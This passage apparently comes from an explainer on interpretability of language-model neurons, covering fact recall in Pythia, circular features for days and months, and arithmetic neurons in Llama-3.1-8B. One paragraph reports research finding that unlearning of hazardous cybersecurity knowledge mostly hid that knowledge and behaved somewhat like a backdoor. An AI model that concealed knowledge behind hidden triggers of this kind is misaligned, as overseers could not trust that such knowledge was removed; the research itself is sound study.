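An edit can even succeed without changing the stored fact. Suppose a model's existing neurons add 3 to the score of "Paris", and an edit adds 8 to the score of "Rome". The model now outputs "Rome", but the existing neurons still add 3 to the score of "Paris".

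### From an athlete's name to a sport

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain recall neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers and ordinary GELU neurons, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Their data covered 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

Their account of the early layers has three stages:

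1. Attention heads copy the earlier parts of the name to its last token, so that "Michael" and "Jordan" are available at the same position.
2. Several MLP blocks, roughly those in layers 2 to 6, combine the parts into a representation of the person.
3. A linear map can then read the person's sport from the residual stream at that position.

They call the result a multi-token embedding, because it represents a whole name the way an ordinary embedding represents one token. The middle stage is necessary because names share parts. "Adam Smith" and "Adam Driver" have little in common, so the model can't store facts about either man in the embedding of "Adam".

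Successful readout by a trained linear classifier is evidence only if the classifier also succeeds on athletes outside its training data. This model's stream has 2,560 dimensions, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can generally fit any assignment of three labels to 1,500 points, even a random one. Nanda and colleagues could also use probes that they derived from the model's own weights. These probes need no training data, so they can't fit chance patterns in it.

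Facts like these should be well suited to superposition. The model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport at the same token, so the two facts can share neurons without being active together. The number of useful facts is also practically endless, which creates an incentive to compress them during training.

### Two hypotheses about the neurons

The simpler hypothesis is that recall takes a single step. Many neurons would each act as an AND of name tokens, like the imagined Michael Jordan neuron, and write the sport directly. A given athlete might activate neurons in several layers, but each would contribute to the answer independently. If so, cutting the connections between the early MLP blocks should have little effect on recall.

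Nanda and colleagues used path patching, which changes what one component receives from another while leaving the rest of the model alone. Interfering with the connections between the early blocks greatly disrupted recall, so the blocks build on one another's outputs.

The second hypothesis, hash and lookup, allows for this. A hash scrambles its input so that similar inputs get dissimilar outputs. The earliest blocks would scramble the tokens of a name into a vector specific to that person, and later blocks would use that vector to look up the person's sport.

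An invented example shows why scrambling would help. Suppose Alex Reed and Sam Cole play baseball, while Alex Cole and Sam Reed play basketball. The basketball players have exactly one of the names Sam and Cole, so telling the sports apart is again an exclusive-or problem. If the stream only adds the directions for the first and last names, no linear map can separate the two sports.

Adding a single neuron, h = ReLU(Alex + Cole − 1), is enough to solve the problem. This neuron is active only for Alex Cole, and the score Sam − Cole + 2h separates the two sports:

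| Name | Sam | Cole | h | Sam − Cole + 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Reed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam Cole | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alex Cole | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sam Reed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron is inactive for Sam Reed, so it doesn't represent basketball. Many other non-linear mixtures of the four names would work equally well, including some that no one could describe. Hänni and colleagues' result about random weights shows the same thing on a larger scale, since a wide enough layer makes combinations readable even if it wasn't trained to do so.

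Pure hash and lookup would therefore leave no meaningful intermediate features to discover. But if it were correct, the sport would become readable only once the lookup began, whereas in Pythia the representation of the sport improved gradually over several blocks. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either pure hypothesis.

### Why the attempt stalled

Nanda and colleagues could not trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer. They also trained toy models to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. These models were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew all the training data and could generate as much as they liked. A shortage of data about athletes was therefore probably not the main obstacle.

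The researchers recommended treating the early blocks as a lookup table and studying the representations that come out of it. Nanda later described the results as fairly negative and took them as a reason to look for other approaches, such as transcoders. The neurons may still have interpretable roles, since the failure concerns one kind of fact in one older model. The researchers were also extrapolating when they suggested that recall of other facts about named people and things works similarly.

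The task may also be harder than most. A model can use many regularities to predict that a sentence about rivers contains "water". But the link between a particular name and a sport is largely arbitrary, so a neuron that helps to recall it is less likely to correspond to a broader concept.

### Answers that add up

A model can recall a fact by combining information from several sources. Suppose a prompt reads "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". Neurons that respond to the name might raise the scores of "baseball" and "Yankees" by 2 each, because both are associated with him. Other neurons, which respond to "plays the sport of", might raise the scores of "baseball" and "tennis" by 2 each. The sum identifies "baseball" as the answer, with a score of 4 against 2 for the others, although each source alone leaves two words tied.

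Shone and Dunlap cite *Fact Finding* and work by Chughtai and colleagues (2024) as evidence for a common objection to studying neurons, which is that recall is spread over too many of them. In their own experiments, they confirmed that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model seemed to recall facts through several interpretable paths.

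The first finding isn't evidence against the second, because several neurons can support the same answer, as with the six neurons for "an". Removing a few of them therefore changes little. This would be true even if every neuron had a perfectly clear meaning, such as "New York teams" or "home runs".

Shone and Dunlap therefore disagree with Nanda's team less than their conclusions suggest, because a neuron's output can be easy to read even if the scrambling that led to it is not. Nanda's team studied how a block works out which person a name refers to, which is a question about inputs. A J-lens reading of a neuron's output can show that the neuron contributes "baseball", but not how it becomes active for Babe Ruth and inactive for another Ruth.

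"Related" is also a loose standard. Neurons for baseball, New York and sport in general are related to Babe Ruth, but also to thousands of other players, so knowing that they took part doesn't explain why the model gave the right answer for him. A stricter test would compare these neurons with the ones the model uses for similar people with different answers, and check whether the differences in neurons predict the differences in answers.

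If a model has several paths to a fact, the fact should be hard to remove. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The more general forms of unlearning seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes a model's behaviour in certain contexts. This resembles the edit from "Paris" to "Rome", in which a new contribution outweighs the old one without erasing it.

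The idea of linear tests describes fact recall fairly well. A linear map can read the sport from the stream, so later neurons and attention heads can use it like any other feature. The idea that each step has its own neuron is not well supported, because researchers who looked for this kind of recall found a computation that they could not assign to single neurons. An AND neuron for Michael Jordan is still a useful illustration of what a neuron can compute.

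### Features that lie on a circle

Numbers raise a different problem, because the usual model gives each feature one direction and a strength. Seven unrelated directions could represent the days of the week, but they wouldn't capture that Monday is close to Tuesday or that Sunday comes before Monday.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle. They also found circles for the months of the year and, in GPT-2, for the years of the twentieth century. To find these circles, they grouped sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then looked at the shape of the activations that each group reconstructed.

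A feature that takes several dimensions, as a circle takes two, is a new kind of feature only if it can't be split into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude together take two dimensions, but they can be treated as separate features because each varies more or less independently of the other. A list of dog breeds takes several, but it also splits into simpler features because only one breed is present at a time. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes allows either kind of split.

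An ideal circle is irreducible. Its points are (cos θ, sin θ), and the two coordinates are not independent, since a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0. They are not mutually exclusive either, because both are non-zero at almost every angle. Real activations only approximate this, so Engels and colleagues used graded measures of how far each group could be split. They ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2, and the days, months and years were among the top 28. The researchers could not tell why they had found so few other interpretable examples.

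These features are still linear in one sense. They lie in a flat plane, and the model adds that plane's contribution to everything else in the stream. The formula for the stream needs only a small change, from Σ a_i f_i to

x ≈ Σ_i V_i f_i

where f_i is now a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a point on a circle, and the columns of V_i are the directions that span its plane.

The circle of seven days fits a representation of time better than seven separate features in superposition. Separate features can also form a regular shape, like the pentagon of five features that Elhage and colleagues observed in toy models, but there would be no reason for unrelated features to follow the order of the week. Mistral 7B also put "very early" on a given day closer to the day before, and "very late" closer to the day after, so positions between the seven points have a sensible meaning.

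Models also use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the day, they moved the model's representation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle.

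A model can represent days or months in a circle and still do arithmetic on them badly. GPT-2 has both circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months.

### What a neuron can read from a circle

To represent the last digit of a number n, place it at

(cos 2πn/10, sin 2πn/10)

Each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so 3, 13 and 23 all land on the same point. Now take a neuron whose input weights have length 1 and point at 3. Its pre-activation, with a bias of −0.5, is cos(36° × (n − 3)) − 0.5:

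| Last digit | Pre-activation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.31 |
| 1 or 5 | −0.19 |
| 0 or 6 | −0.81 |
| 7 or 9 | −1.31 |
| 8 | −1.50 |

The neuron is active for last digits 2, 3 and 4. With a bias of −0.9 it would be active only for 3, and with no bias it would be active for 1 to 5. The neuron still performs a linear test, since its boundary is a straight line that cuts off part of the circle.

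Storing a number n on a circle lets a single neuron detect a range that repeats, such as 2 to 4 and 12 to 14. If the stream instead stored n as a strength along one direction, a neuron reading only that direction could test whether n is above or below some value, but it could not pick out even the single range 2 to 4. On a circle with a period of 2, even numbers land at (1, 0) and odd numbers at (−1, 0). Both points lie on one line, so parity needs only one direction.

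One circle can't identify a number by itself. Period 10 gives the last digit but can't distinguish 4 from 14. Period 100 distinguishes all the numbers from 1 to 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little interference could confuse them. Several circles together are more reliable. Suppose a model scores each candidate answer m by adding cos(2π(n − m)/T) over the periods T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, where n is the true sum:

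| Candidate | Score with all six periods | Score without period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the correct sum | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| off by 1 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| off by 2 | 3.27 | 2.27 |
| off by 10 | 3.12 | 2.12 |
| off by 100 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

With all six periods, a softmax makes the correct sum about 19 times as likely as either of its neighbours. Without the circle for parity, the ratio falls to about 2.6. An answer that is off by 100 always ties with the correct one, because all six periods divide 100.

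### Adding by multiplying

To add two numbers on a circle, a model has to add their angles. If α and β are the angles of the two numbers, the position of the sum follows from two identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Every term is a product of one reading of the first number and one reading of the second. A gated neuron multiplies two readings, so it is well suited to the job. The SiLU in the gate distorts the product, but a second neuron can correct this exactly. If both sets of its input weights are the reverse of the first neuron's and its output vector is the same, the two activations add up to

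SiLU(g)u + SiLU(−g)(−u) = gu

since SiLU(g) − SiLU(−g) = g. Each of the four products needs one such pair, so eight gated neurons could add two numbers on one circle.

For example, for 8 + 6 with a period of 10, the angles are 288 and 216 degrees. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which places the sum at 144 degrees, the position of the digit 4. The carry into the tens has to come from circles with longer periods.

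With a period of 2, one product is enough, and the calculation is another case of exclusive-or. If 1 represents even and −1 represents odd, the parity of the sum is the product of the two numbers' parities.

### How Llama works out the month

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, investigated how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using circular representations of ordinary decimal numbers, and only then converts 14 into February. It doesn't start at August on a circle of months and rotate six steps, as one might expect.

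To locate the addition, they trained a small set of directions in the stream to carry one variable, such as the starting month. They then swapped the stream's component along these directions between two prompts. If the swap moves "October" into a question about two months after April, the model should answer "December". Swaps made just before the MLP block of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, worked more than 95% of the time for the starting month, day or hour and for the number of steps. Immediately after that block, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and the answer was available in the stream instead.

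This locates the step but doesn't show whether the model counts in twelves or in tens. Feucht and colleagues tested that by moving the answer between addition prompts and questions about months. When they moved it from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, a question about six months after August made an addition prompt produce 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompt, so the model had not yet reduced the sums to a month.

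Transfers from addition to months, days and hours succeeded at least 40% of the time. Transfers from months to addition succeeded just over 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 more than the expected sum. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds in questions about months, because the sums are always small. That explanation fits the tie in the table above, since 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles.

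The model can also add correctly but fail to convert the sum to a month. It often gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues transferred the answer from these failed prompts into an addition prompt, the model gave the correct sum, 30 in this example, in 63% of cases.

Like Engels and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the token for the month. But at the last token, where the model does the addition, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Both sets of results can be right, because moving a day or month around its circle shows that the model reads the concept from the circle, not that it does the addition there.

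### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then searched layer 18 for the neurons responsible. They projected each neuron's output vector onto the 16 directions that carry the sum, and selected the 28 neurons whose projection was more than 0.4 times as long as the full vector. For a random vector in the 4,096-dimensional stream, this ratio would typically be about 0.06.

These 28 neurons make up 0.2% of the layer, and the model uses them for all four tasks. The same threshold also selected 16 of them for months, 15 for days, and nearly all for hours. Ablating the 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Ablating every other MLP neuron in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%, and most of the new errors involved two large numbers, so the search may have missed some neurons with long periods.

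Each neuron has a period. A neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. The neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

In the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use their two sets of input weights as the identities suggest: one set responds to the starting point and the other to the number of steps. One neuron's gate opens when the hour is a multiple of 5, and its second set of weights responds when the number of steps leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron would respond to six hours after 15:00, for example. But a sum that leaves a remainder of 1 can also come from remainders of 2 and 4, or 3 and 3, and other neurons have to respond to those. In plain addition prompts,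 both sets of weights in all 28 neurons respond to a mix of the two numbers.

The neurons in a group produce the answer together. Each neuron adds an arrow to the group's circle. Its output vector fixes the arrow's direction, and its activation sets the length. Combined, the arrows point to the position of the sum. For example, when the problem is to find the time four hours after 18:00, the groups with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 each point to the position of 22 on their own circle.

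Two neurons handle parity. Their output vectors are almost identical within the directions that carry the sum, but one has only negative activations, so their contributions point in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues ablated just these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, much as expected from the table of scores.

Feucht and colleagues could steer the model's answers about months, days and hours using directions they had found with addition prompts, but only by making the signal ten times as strong as normal, so the model probably relies on other information too. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by their influence, the top 40 for arithmetic prompts included between 61% and 93% of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found for the various tasks. This helps confirm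 the earlier result, although the two teams share several members. Shilov and colleagues also found a group of eight neurons for addition, in layers 18 and 19, when they searched for neuron communities.

### Heuristics or an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) described arithmetic neurons differently. According to Shilov and colleagues' summary, Nikankin's team found small sets of neurons that implement heuristics, which are rough rules that narrow down the answer without determining it. One such heuristic is to detect whether one of the numbers lies in a certain range.

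Several heuristics can together produce an exact answer. For 38 + 47, some neurons might promote numbers from 80 to 89, while others promote numbers that end in 5. Only 85 gets support from both groups. In the Babe Ruth example, the answer was likewise the one word that two partial sources had in common.

The two descriptions of arithmetic may apply to some of the same neurons. The neuron that pointed at 3 looks, on its own, like a heuristic for last digits from 2 to 4. A neuron can also use a circle to detect a wider range of numbers. If the circle has a period of 100, a neuron that points at 65 with a bias of −0.94 is active from 60 to 70. But the margin is only about 0.01 for weights of length 1 and a circle of radius 1, so the neuron would often be wrong about numbers near the edge of its range unless the circle were much larger than the interference.

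The descriptions make different predictions about groups of neurons. If the heuristics are unrelated rules, their ranges and output directions could be arranged in any way that works. If the neurons use a circle, those in a group must share a period, and their output directions must add up to the right angle for every sum. Feucht and colleagues observed this pattern in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which is good evidence for an organised method there, though other models or layers could rely on looser rules.

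Addition gives clearer evidence than recall that neurons perform linear tests. Each reading compares the residual stream with a fixed direction, and the product of two readings explains much of what the neurons do. The assumption that each concept has one direction needs amending, because a number corresponds to a position on each of several circles, which lie in different planes. Researchers can describe what activates each of the 28 neurons, but no single description would reveal that the layer is adding.

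The account is also incomplete as an example of composition, because Feucht and colleagues showed that later layers turn 14 into "February" but did not study how. The neurons that convert a decimal sum to a month, a day or an hour remain unknown. The model seems to make many of its mistakes at this step.
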